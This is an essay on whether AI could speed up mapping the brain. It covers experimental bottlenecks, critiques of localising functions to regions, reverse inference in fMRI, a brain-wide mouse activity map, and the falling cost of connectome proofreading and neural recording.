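In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude, the AI made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to check each line by hand. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

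When an AI can quickly check a proof, it can try an argument, find the faulty step and try again thousands of times in a day. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast this with biomedical research, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". Getting only partial information may be the worst of these problems for brain mapping. If silencing some of a mouse's neurons doesn't change how it behaves, researchers may need more mice to tell whether those neurons are irrelevant, others have taken over, or the test was too crude.

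Systems that do research by themselves show the same divide. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, found only nine that complete the cycle from hypothesis to test to new hypothesis. Seven of them rely on an automatic check, such as running code. Only one, CAMEO, had outside confirmation from physical experiments. CAMEO is a 2020 system for discovering materials, and it did not use a language model. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that AI will speed up different fields at different rates, depending on how far each can remove the delays in checking.

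In brain mapping, a checker can compare software's tracing of a neuron with existing microscope images, but finding out what the neuron does requires a living animal or a patient. Psychology falls somewhere between, because many of its experiments need new data from people but can run online. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that designs experiments, gathers data on human behaviour, analyses them and revises its theories. Such experiments could greatly speed up the study of what people do, and so help define the functions that a map should contain, but they do not show which parts of the brain carry out those functions.

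The speed of checking is only one reason that AI does better in some fields than in others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a test that all three helped to run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

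Two papers make a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have appeared since. More importantly, the agents ran their experiments on computers, so they failed because of poor judgement, not because animals or microscopes held them back. A superintelligent AI would by definition have good judgement. The chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe may therefore delay such an AI, but once it arrived, the need for physical tests would slow brain mapping, not the chasm.

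### Can intelligence get round its own bottlenecks?

Kording and Marinescu accept that gains from AI could continue without limit if technology gradually turned physical tasks into virtual ones. Mineault's plan to move neuroscience from laboratories into software is an attempt to do this. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, instead calls on researchers to invent ways around the slow steps of laboratory biology. It describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which AI will speed up biology, but researchers first have to make experiments easier and faster to run.

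Robots may improve faster than their price history suggests. One reader of Kording's essay objected that poor software may hold them back more than poor hardware does. If so, a sufficiently intelligent AI would speed up physical work almost as much as thought. An essay on the blog Noahpinion suggests that AI could learn skills nobody has written down by recording skilled workers with cameras and sensors. Brain surgery on a mouse depends on such skills. The same essay also quotes the writer Clifford Sosin, who takes the opposite view, arguing that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but "doesn't produce new facts".

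Kapoor and colleagues take a middle position, using clinical trials as their example. They agree with sceptics that trials would hold up an AI that discovered drugs quickly, but think sceptics should also ask whether trials themselves could be faster.

The strength of this reply depends on how long each round of invention takes. In a field made up entirely of projects like the 80 per cent project, with thinking 100 times faster, ten years would bring 48 years' worth of progress at the old rate if the physical part never changed. If new tools halved the physical time every two years, the total would be about 220 years' worth. If each halving took five years, because the tools themselves had to go through slow experiments, it would be about 70. If half of the physical time were growth and learning that no tool could shorten, the field would never go more than about 9 times faster than before.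 Amodei's argument needs tools to arrive quickly and to work on most of the slow steps, and the history of optogenetics only partly supports it.

Better evidence could settle much of this. Laboratories could measure f directly by recording how long each step of a mapping project takes and whether it has to wait for another. Jones suggests estimating θ by improving some research tasks, leaving others alone and measuring the effect on the final result. He points to PaperBench as a model for measuring which tasks AI can take over. That test divides 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and a version for neuroscience would have to include surgery, animal training and imaging as well as code.

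The most useful figures would come from following the same laboratories for several years as their AI improves. If only the analysis gets faster, experiments do limit the speed. If the months of animal work also shrink, or the AI reaches equally reliable conclusions with fewer rounds of experiments, it is getting around that limit. An increase in published papers would not show either, because a laboratory might just have bought more microscopes.

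## The case that functions do not belong to single regions

The arguments about talent and experiments both depend on there being something definite to map, which some neuroscientists doubt. They think that one brain region serves many functions, that one function uses many regions, and that everyday words such as "attention" or "memory" may not correspond to any single brain process.

### Doubts about "attention" and "emotion"

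The amygdala, a small cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain, is popularly known as the brain's fear centre. Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022) reject that description in *Refocusing neuroscience*. Part of the amygdala connects with areas throughout the cortex and with the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, so they expect it to take part in thought and action as well as emotion. People also notice a picture sooner if it was previously paired with an electric shock, and signals from the amygdala to visual areas may contribute to this effect. Someone mapping brain function could list the effect under emotion, attention or vision, with no anatomical reason to prefer one.

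Pessoa and colleagues add that the labels are often circular. Researchers call a process emotional because it involves the amygdala, and count the amygdala as part of the emotional brain because it is involved in fear. Many of the labels are also far older than neuroscience. Aristotle asked whether someone can perceive two things at once, and psychologists still study this as a question about attention. Pessoa and colleagues call such labels "epistemically sterile", meaning that research organised around them produces little knowledge.

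Pessoa and colleagues would rather start from what animals do. When a grazing animal notices a cheetah, its decision to run depends on how hungry it is, whether it has a clear route to safety, whether the cheetah is alone or approaching, and what happened in earlier encounters. We could describe parts of this as attention, memory, emotion and decision-making, but the researchers doubt that the brain has a separate system for each. They want neuroscientists to study how large circuits change from moment to moment during natural behaviour.

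Starting from behaviour would not produce a simple map either. Pessoa and colleagues expect that different circuits can support the same behaviour and that one circuit can support several. They admit that their own term, "threat assessment", is shorthand for many related processes. Their proposal may lead to better experiments, but its terms, like the ones they replace, don't match regions.

The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston made a milder proposal in 2005. They agreed that a region can do different things depending on which other regions it is working with, but argued that its fixed connections limit the range. They suggested finding a more abstract label that covers everything the region does. For example, one area on the underside of the brain is active in many tasks that seem to have little in common, except that each combines something perceived with something done. Price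 and Friston labelled its function "sensorimotor integration". With good labels of this kind, we could predict the function from the region and the region from the function.

The weakness of this approach is that a label can be true of every task and still be uninformative. We can't tell from "sensorimotor integration" whether someone is reading aloud or catching a ball. A more informative map would describe what each region does in combination with others, but it would be much larger. For 279 regions, a list of single functions has 279 entries, while a list of every pair has 279 × 278 / 2 = 38,781, not counting groups of three.

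### Reverse inference

Most fMRI studies start from a mental process, such as memory, and look for the regions that become active when volunteers use it. In reverse inference, the researcher instead sees that a region is active and concludes that the volunteer was using a particular process. In an influential 2006 paper, the psychologist Russell Poldrack argued that this is often a mistake, because many different processes can activate the same region.

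*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, a paper on the use of brain scans in consumer research, explains the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(COG | ACT) = P(ACT | COG) × P(COG) / P(ACT)

COG means that the process took place and ACT that the region was active. P(COG) is the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan, and P(COG | ACT) is its probability once we know the region was active. Suppose the region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that use the process and 40 per cent of those that do not. If the process had a 50 per cent chance to begin with, activity raises it to

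(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67.

If the process had only a 20 per cent chance of being present beforehand, activity in the region raises that to 33 per cent, so the process is still more likely to be absent than present. How much we learn from the activity depends on how rarely the region is active without the process.

| Active when the process is used | Active when it is not | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 20% |
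|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 67% |

The starting probability depends on the task. A researcher who asks volunteers to memorise a list can be fairly sure that the volunteers used memory, but then the scan adds little. The inference would be most useful when nobody knows which processes a task involves, but in that case it works only if the active region does almost nothing besides the process being inferred.

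The anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the midline of the brain, became a standard example of the mistake. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study of how people think about their ideal selves, recounts that early work found this area responds when a task creates mental conflict. In many later papers, researchers took activity there as a sign of conflict, until it was found that effort activates the area too, even without conflict. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from December 2025, makes the same objection to the brain-scan evidence for a well-known theory that moral judgement combines an emotional process with a reasoning one.

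*When fixing problems kills personal development* rightly says that some researchers were too pessimistic in taking Poldrack to have shown that all reverse inference is invalid. Several weak clues can add up. If three regions each had the 80 and 40 per cent rates above, and their activity were otherwise independent, finding all three active would raise a 20 per cent chance to 67 per cent. Real regions are not independent, but software can learn from examples how much each one adds. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) used almost 7,000 activity maps from 837 people in 30 studies to link brain structures with functions in both directions. To compare tasks from different laboratories, it described them in a shared vocabulary. Software trained this way can recognise a process from a pattern spread over many regions, but only if the vocabulary already includes that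 process.

### One decision across a mouse's brain

Human scans are too blurred to show what individual neurons contribute to a function. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories in Europe and the United States, therefore chose to study decisions in mice. In *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (2017), Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues explained that decisions probably involve many brain structures at once, so the group would train mice on one standard task and coordinate its recordings across the whole brain. Previously, laboratories had recorded different regions during different tasks, so their results were hard to combine.

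*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents the map. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice to turn a wheel with their front paws to centre a striped patch that appeared on the left or right of a screen. The mice received a drop of water for a correct choice, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The patch appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for a while, then the more likely side switched without warning. On some trials the patch was not visible, so the mice could only guess from recent trials. They chose correctly on 81 per cent of all trials and 59 per cent of those with no visible patch.

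The researchers inserted silicon probes 699 times and reached 279 brain areas. Their software separated the signals into 621,733 units, which the paper's abstract calls neurons. But many units mix spikes from several cells, and only 75,708 passed the tests for a single, well-isolated neuron. The main analyses used 62,857 of these in 201 regions.

| Signal | How widely it was spread |
|---|---|
| Side on which the patch appeared | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% even in the visual cortex; 104 regions when researchers pooled the neurons in each |
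| Choice the mouse was about to make | 4% of neurons, most often in the hindbrain, cerebellum, midbrain and thalamus |
| Reward or error | Nearly every region |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 of 201 regions |

The results for reward and wheel speed may exaggerate how many regions these functions need. Mice lick when they get water, and much of the activity after a reward rose and fell with the licking, about ten times a second. Movement also changes what the animal feels and sees, and how alert it is, so activity related to movement could appear in regions that do not help produce it. The choice signal is harder to attribute to something else, because Meshulam and colleagues measured it before the first detectable movement and controlled for the side on which the patch appeared. They conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few systems handle a given behaviour.

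Still, like any activity map, this one can't show which areas the choice depends on, because signals about a decision could reach areas that had no role in making it. Perturbation experiments on the same task could identify those areas, but only for one kind of decision. Different areas may matter when a mouse chooses a mate or flees from an owl.

The map also combines recordings from different animals, since most sessions used only two probes at a time. Newer probes cover more of the brain at once. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two probes to record from 3,072 channels while mice made trained sequences of licks. They could work out details of the movements from neurons in more than 20 regions, so activity related to this second task was also widespread.

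### Two problems with human brain scans

Other doubts about maps of human brain function concern how researchers have studied the brain more than how it is organised. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) describes a test in which 70 teams received the same fMRI scans of 108 people making decisions about gains and losses. Each team reported whether the scans supported nine hypotheses, each about activity in a specific region. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams said yes, compared with about 6 per cent for three others and between 21 and 37 per cent for the remaining five. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent.

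The teams' underlying maps were more alike than their conclusions, and when the organisers combined the maps, they found a clear consensus about which regions were active. The usual statistics for combining results assume that each result comes from separate data, but the teams all analysed the same data. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet, 2025) presents methods that account for this. If 70 analyses each had a correlation of 0.5 with the others, treating them as independent would make the combined test score about six times too high.

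Researchers have since repeated the exercise with fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. According to *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), at least 80 per cent of 38 teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the group as a whole. An AI could do much more to solve this problem because it could run every reasonable analysis of a dataset and combine the results without waiting for new scans.

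Small samples cause a different problem. Many researchers look for links between differences in people's brains and differences in their abilities or mental health. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined such links in three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In the main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a brain measure and a psychological one was 0.01, and the largest reproducible correlation was 0.16. The typical study in the field had about 25 participants. With so few, chance could move a correlation by 0.5 in either direction, so two studies of the same link could reach opposite conclusions.

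A study needs about 7.85 / r² people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of r in a single test at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. That is about 310 people for a correlation of 0.16 and 2,200 for one of 0.06. Only 1 per cent of the links Marek and colleagues measured were stronger than 0.06.

Several groups have since looked for ways to study fewer people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that models combining signals from many regions can give reproducible results with moderate samples. *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior* (2026) found consistent links with about 500 people when volunteers did tasks in the scanner. Longer scans help too. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide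 association studies*, found that 14-minute scans of 200 people predicted cognitive scores with a correlation of 0.33. Scanning about four times as long raised this to 0.40, but scanning 3.5 times as many people raised it to 0.45. They recommend scans of at least 30 minutes.

Ordinary practice has changed more slowly. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies and found a median sample of 101 participants. Only 5 per cent of the studies had registered a plan in advance, yet 96 per cent reported at least one significant link. Many of those links are probably false, and an AI that learned from the published literature would have to discount them.

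These findings concern differences between people, such as why one person has a better memory than another. They don't address which parts of the brain memory depends on, so they don't show that functions are spread across the brain. Marek and colleagues contrast their results with lesion studies and studies that compare scans of the same person, where effects are larger. The need for large samples also wouldn't delay a well-funded AI for long. Scanning 2,200 people for half an hour each takes 1,100 hours, which ten scanners working eight hours a day could finish in two weeks. At the $1,000 an hour that Marek and colleagues quote, the scanning would cost about $1.1 million, plus the expense of recruiting volunteers.

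### Functions that are well localised

Some functions clearly do depend on particular regions. Damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, leaves a person blind in the matching part of the visual field. Damage to the motor cortex weakens the opposite side of the body. Small areas also respond reliably to faces, buildings or written text. *Neuroscout, a unified platform for generalizable and reproducible fMRI research* treats these responses as established enough to test its software against them across twenty studies.

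Even the mouse map partly fits this picture. The signal for the patch appeared in the thalamus's visual relay after about 34 milliseconds and in the primary visual cortex after about 42. It reached several areas of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 to 120. Likewise, a few areas could be indispensable for movement even though faint traces of it appear all over the brain. One could therefore reasonably expect an AI to help finish a map of early vision, movement control or certain parts of language. The doubts apply much more to attention, emotion and decision-making.

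Part of the disagreement may also come from the word "function". *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) points out that neuroscientists use it both for abilities of a whole person, such as speaking, and for the smaller processes they divide those abilities into. Speaking could involve dozens of regions even if each did one specific job. Defenders of localisation can therefore accept that abilities are widely spread and still hope to find a region for each component. Price and Friston attempt this with their more abstract labels, but nobody yet knows whether the components can be matched to regions so neatly.

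Another reply is that a function can be real without having its own brain region. *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds* (2024) argues that we identify a capacity by what it does, particularly by the behaviour it produces. On this view, memory could be one capacity even if it used half the brain, much as a company's accounts department is one department even if its staff work in several buildings. This would justify using the word "memory" for a single capacity, but it wouldn't support a map that assigns one function to each region.

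### Could an AI find better terms?

AI already helps to draw the boundaries of brain regions, and it might also find better names for what they do. Suppose it had recordings of 300 regions during 1,000 tasks. It could arrange them in a table A, with a row for each task and a column for each region, and look for a small number of hidden components, perhaps 20, that account for most of the activity:

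A ≈ W × H

W gives how much each task uses each component, and H gives how much each region contributes to each component. If the 20 components also predicted activity in tasks the AI had not seen, they would be serious candidates for a new list of functions. Some might resemble "attention" or "memory", while others might have no existing name.

The table does not determine a unique set of components. For any invertible 20-by-20 matrix R, (W × R) × (R⁻¹ × H) equals W × H, so other sets of components fit the data equally well. To choose among them, the AI would need either a further rule, such as preferring components that involve few regions, or experiments. If a component is real, silencing the regions that contribute most to it should impair the tasks that use it but not other tasks.

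Psychologists designed most laboratory tasks to isolate attention, memory and the other traditional functions, so an AI that analysed the existing data might simply rediscover those functions. Studying natural behaviour, as Pessoa and colleagues advise, would avoid this problem but would require mostly new recordings.

Researchers have long tried to revise the list, but *Language and/or memory* (2025) found that they still had not agreed on a better one two decades after Price and Friston's paper. It gave the many-to-many relation between functions and regions as one of at least four reasons. An AI that could consider the whole literature at once might do better than a committee of specialists, if the literature covers enough kinds of behaviour.

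Whether new terms would answer the original question depends on what the person wants to know. A surgeon who asks whether removing some tissue will affect a patient's speech could get a direct answer, because the AI could translate its components back into what the patient can or can't do. Someone who asks where attention is in the brain might learn instead that several processes share the name and have no common location. That would replace the question, but it would still be progress. Chemists made similar progress when they asked what substance burning things give off and learned that burning things take up oxygen.

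This makes it harder to judge a claim that an AI has mapped brain function in five years, since a new vocabulary could make almost any map look complete. A fair test must use terms that both sides accept. For example, the AI could predict which abilities an injury would impair in patients it had never seen, before anyone examined them. If it succeeded, even people who think prediction falls short of explanation would have evidence that the map was useful.

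## How fast brain mapping has gone so far

Predicting that an AI would map the brain ten times faster requires knowing how fast mapping goes now. The speed differs between wiring, activity and regions, and AI has already made mapping wiring and regions considerably faster. This progress also comes from a small number of people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and they doubt that the total exceeds 5,000 even when it includes people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

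### From one worm to a fly's nervous system

Researchers traced the 302 neurons of the first roundworm connectome by hand and published it in 1986. Jain and Lichtman write that this took a decade, while *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) gives 16 years. By 2021 researchers could map eight worms in two years. Jain and Lichtman call this a fortyfold speedup, because output rose from a tenth of a worm a year to four worms a year. The time needed to get a result fell only fivefold, from ten years to two.

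For more than three decades, the worm was the only animal with a complete connectome. The larger maps all came after 2019, according to the dates in MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* and Zanichelli and colleagues' survey.

| Year | Map | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm | 302 |
| 2020 | About a third of a female fly's brain | 25,000 |
| 2023 | Fly larva | 3,000 |
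| 2024 | Whole brain of a female fly | about 140,000 |
| 2025 | Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | about 120,000, mostly not proofread |
| 2026 | Brain and nerve cord of a male fly | about 166,700 |

Gerry Rubin championed the fly project as director of Janelia, a research campus in Virginia. At the start, he estimated that tracing the fly brain by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years. Janelia's *Unveiling the Biggest and Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain Yet* (2020) reports this figure and his estimate that Google's tracing software had made the work more than ten times faster.

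Mapping the male fly took far less labour than Rubin had feared. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, estimate that proofreading its 166,691 neurons took 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. Rubin's estimate, which assumed a brain of 100,000 neurons, works out at 100 hours per neuron. If his guess about tracing by hand was right, software has cut human labour per neuron almost 200-fold. A superintelligent AI would have to improve on that already faster process.

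The finished map still has gaps. Berg and colleagues are confident that they found essentially every neuron they could trace, but only 40.1 per cent of the connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. The rest have at least one end on a loose fragment that nobody has attached to a cell. These fragments tend to be small, and the map is at least as good as earlier fly connectomes, but an AI that attached the remaining fragments would still add a great many connections.

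The project also took longer than the amount of labour would suggest. In January 2020 Janelia expected to finish imaging the male fly that year and to complete a connectome of a whole fly nervous system by 2022. Berg and colleagues released the connectome in October 2025, and the journal *Cell* published it in September 2026. Janelia already had nearly 50 tracers and proofreaders in 2020, enough to do 44 person-years of work in about a year. But they also worked on other maps, and the project required aligning the images, running the software and sorting the neurons into more than 11,000 types. Much of the delay would probably have happened even with more proofreaders.

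### How software traces a neuron

A greyscale microscope image shows the cut ends of thousands of fibres packed together. Segmentation means deciding which parts of each image belong to which cell. Older programs first found the boundaries between cells, then filled in the areas between the boundaries, and finally linked the filled areas from slice to slice.

Google's flood-filling networks replaced these stages with one. The network starts from a single point inside a neuron and works outwards. At each step, it uses the image and what it has already filled in to predict whether the neighbouring points belong to the same cell. The team trained it on neurons that people had traced and checked. According to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), Google released an automatic reconstruction of a female fly's brain in 2019. Researchers did not publish a proofread map of a whole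 female fly brain until 2024.

Proofreaders spent much of that time fixing places where the software had split one neuron into pieces or merged different neurons. Merges usually take longer to fix, so engineers tune the software to leave fibres separate in uncertain cases, which produces more splits. For the male fly, the software produced about 90 million segments, or more than 500 for every neuron in the final map.

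*Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Janelia team dealt with these errors. Proofreaders first cut apart the false merges. The software then showed them pairs of fragments that might belong together, and they accepted or rejected each pair. Finally, they took loose fragments, starting with those that had the most synapses, and searched for the neuron each belonged to. This last step is the slowest because the proofreader has to consider every place where the fragment might connect. There were far too many fragments to examine them all.

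Janelia used its own staff for proofreading, but other groups have shared the work more widely. For the female fly brain, fly laboratories first corrected the neurons they cared about, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge then did most of the rest. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that volunteers around the world also contributed. Nobody has enough volunteers for a mouse brain, whose neurons are much larger and have many more branches. Schons says in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

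The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain, but researchers have comprehensively traced only about 1,500 of them, according to *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025). *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that the map had received 1,046,656 corrections by September 2024. That would average about 700 for each of the 1,500 neurons, but some corrections were to other cells, and software made some of them. In the human sample of the same size, proofreaders have finished 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

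### What a mouse brain would cost

The cost of reconstructing a neuron, adjusted for inflation, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on small animals. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, attributes the fall to faster electron microscopes and automated tissue handling as well as tracing software. At the earlier rate, the worm's whole nervous system would have cost about $5 million. A fly's nervous system has about 550 times as many neurons and would cost about $17 million at $100 a neuron.

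A halving every five years or so would produce the same fall, but the price depends heavily on the animal.

| Map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm (1986), all steps | about $16,500 |
| Recent work on flies and larval zebrafish, all steps | about $100 |
| Rodent, proofreading only, according to Schons | about $1,000 |
| Mouse, all steps, to keep the total near $1 billion | about $10 |
| Human, all steps, to keep the total near $1 billion | about $0.01 |

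The best-known estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain comes from Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research. Its 2023 report estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, who summarises these figures, adds that 20 electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years and that the whole project could take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Finishing that work in 15 years would require about 7,000 full-time proofreaders, and finishing it in 7 would require about 14,000. Even the lower number is more people than Zanichelli and colleagues think the entire field contains.

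Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, concludes from Wellcome's figures that proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost. Payne's own breakdown allows $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. With those amounts, proofreading is the largest cost whether it takes $7 billion or $21 billion, but its share is 86 per cent at the lower figure and 95 per cent at the higher.

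The estimates for a single neuron are much less consistent. Wellcome's total comes to about three hours, or $100 to $300, for each of 70 million neurons. At Schons's $1,000 a neuron, proofreading would cost $70 billion, and at 40 hours a neuron it would take 1.4 million person-years. The estimates probably differ in part because they set different standards for how complete a neuron must be. Wellcome's three hours is close to the figure for the human sample, where reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a human brain would take roughly 300 billion hours at that rate. That is 150 million person-years, so a human connectome isn't feasible until software does almost all of the checking.

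### Cutting the proofreading

Software can learn from every correction a proofreader makes. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on 40,000 decisions by Janelia's proofreaders about whether two fragments belonged together, then tested it on another 20,000. Only a fifth of the suggested pairs were true matches. If proofreaders had checked only the fifth of pairs that the network rated most promising, they would have found 90 per cent of the true matches with 20 per cent of the effort.

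They then ran the network on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them to neurons, with an expected error rate below 3 per cent. A person working at the usual rate of 200 fragments a day would have needed four years to do the same. Yet these additions raised the share of complete connections by only 1.3 percentage points. The fragments that remain after proofreading are so numerous and so small that even a large saving in labour can improve the map only slightly.

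Two proofreaders checked a sample of the network's suggestions, and sometimes they disagreed or marked a case as impossible to decide from the image. A superintelligent AI might do better by using the shape of the whole neuron or the cells it connects to, but it would need a better image if the existing one does not contain the answer.

Google's newer system, PATHFINDER, already uses shape. It proposes ways to assemble fragments into a neuron and checks whether the result has plausible branches and curves. Schons writes that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Januszewski and Rieger have since improved it by adding artificial neurons to its training data. To make these, they trained a second model on 1,795 mouse axons until experts could not tell its fragments from real ones. The extra examples reduced errors by 4.4 per cent, which they say would save 157 person-years on a whole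 mouse brain.

We can use that figure to estimate how much human labour PATHFINDER still requires. If 157 person-years are 4.4 per cent of the total, the total is about 3,600 person-years. At the proofreading speed Schons gives, 67,200 cubic microns an hour, a mouse brain would take between 3,100 and 3,400 person-years. The two results agree well, though both depend on tests of the same system on small pieces of mouse brain. They suggest that PATHFINDER requires about 28 times less labour than Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years, so the 80-fold figure must start from a higher estimate.

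At Wellcome's cost per person-year, 3,600 person-years would cost between $250 million and $760 million. This fits Zanichelli and colleagues' judgement that the latest software reduces the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If they are right, AI that was far from superintelligent had removed most of the largest cost in mapping a mouse brain by 2025. The saving in time would be smaller. Even with no proofreading, Wellcome's 17-year plan would still need five years of imaging, so without more microscopes it could be at most about three times faster.

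The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make the images easier to trace. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 different protein tags into a mouse's brain. Each neuron takes up a random selection, which serves as a barcode. Researchers then swell the tissue fivefold, stain the tags a few at a time and photograph them with a light microscope. Two fibres that look alike in a greyscale image usually carry different barcodes, so the software is less likely to merge them. It can also match the two ends of a broken fibre across a damaged slice, which is very hard from shape alone.

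In the pilot study, software could follow labelled neurons eight times further before making an error than it could in a single-colour version of the same images. Payne and colleagues did not compare their method with electron microscopy and Google's best software, so the result does not show which approach is ahead. The 18 tags allow 262,143 barcodes, and 80 per cent of the cells had one that no other cell in the sample shared. Giving every neuron in a mouse a different barcode would take at least 27 tags, though it matters most that neighbouring neurons have different barcodes.

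The pilot covered 10 million cubic microns, or about 1/45,000 of a mouse brain. E11 Bio hopes to increase the volume tenfold each year. At that rate, starting from October 2025, it would reach a whole mouse brain around the middle of 2030, a few months later than Payne predicted in 2024. Payne also expected the total cost to fall at least 100-fold. But the raw images alone could cost more than $1 billion to store online, so the software would have to compress them as they arrived.

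Researchers could save work by stopping proofreading sooner. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that some simple measures of the whole network stabilize as corrections accumulate. Researchers who need only those measures could stop at that point. Someone asking how two particular neurons connect would still need those neurons to be reconstructed correctly.

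In 2023, Schons found the idea of brain emulation absurd. He now thinks that PATHFINDER, barcodes and better methods of swelling tissue could together deliver a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have already used expansion microscopy to image whole mouse brains, much faster than electron microscopes could but at lower resolution.

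### Recording more neurons at once

Progress in recording brain activity has come mainly from better instruments. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Since then, probes with more recording sites and microscopes that film glowing neurons have sped up this growth.

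How much brain recording has improved depends on what we count. Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of readings per second, counting at most 200 readings a second for each neuron. By this measure, recording capacity grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling every 2.6 years. Schons starts in the 1980s, when electrodes could sample perhaps five cells 200 times a second, for a total of 1,000 readings a second. He estimates that the best imaging today takes about a million readings a second, a 1,000-fold increase in 40 years, or one doubling every four years.

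The number of neurons recorded at once has grown faster than the number of readings taken from them. The rise from five neurons to a million took 17.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. But filming a million neurons at two frames a second misses most of each neuron's activity, whereas the old electrodes recorded every spike. Electrode recordings have grown more slowly, from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand.

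Going from the present one million neurons to all 86 billion in a human brain would take log₂(86,000) = 16.4 doublings, or about 121 years at one doubling every 7.4 years. The table gives the same calculation for faster rates and for a mouse with 70 million neurons, assuming that the number of neurons reached grows as fast as the number of readings.

| Time to double | Years to record a whole mouse brain | Years to record a whole human brain |
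|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years (Stevenson and Kording) | 45 | 121 |
| 4 years (from Schons's figures) | 25 | 66 |
| 2.6 years (from Zanichelli and colleagues' figures) | 16 | 43 |

Even 121 years is too optimistic for people, because that estimate starts from the million neurons recorded in mice with an added gene and a window in the skull. In humans, surgeons can record about a hundred neurons from one probe. Going from a hundred neurons to the whole brain would take 29.7 doublings, or 220 years at the old rate. These estimates also assume that growth continues, although physical limits may stop it first.

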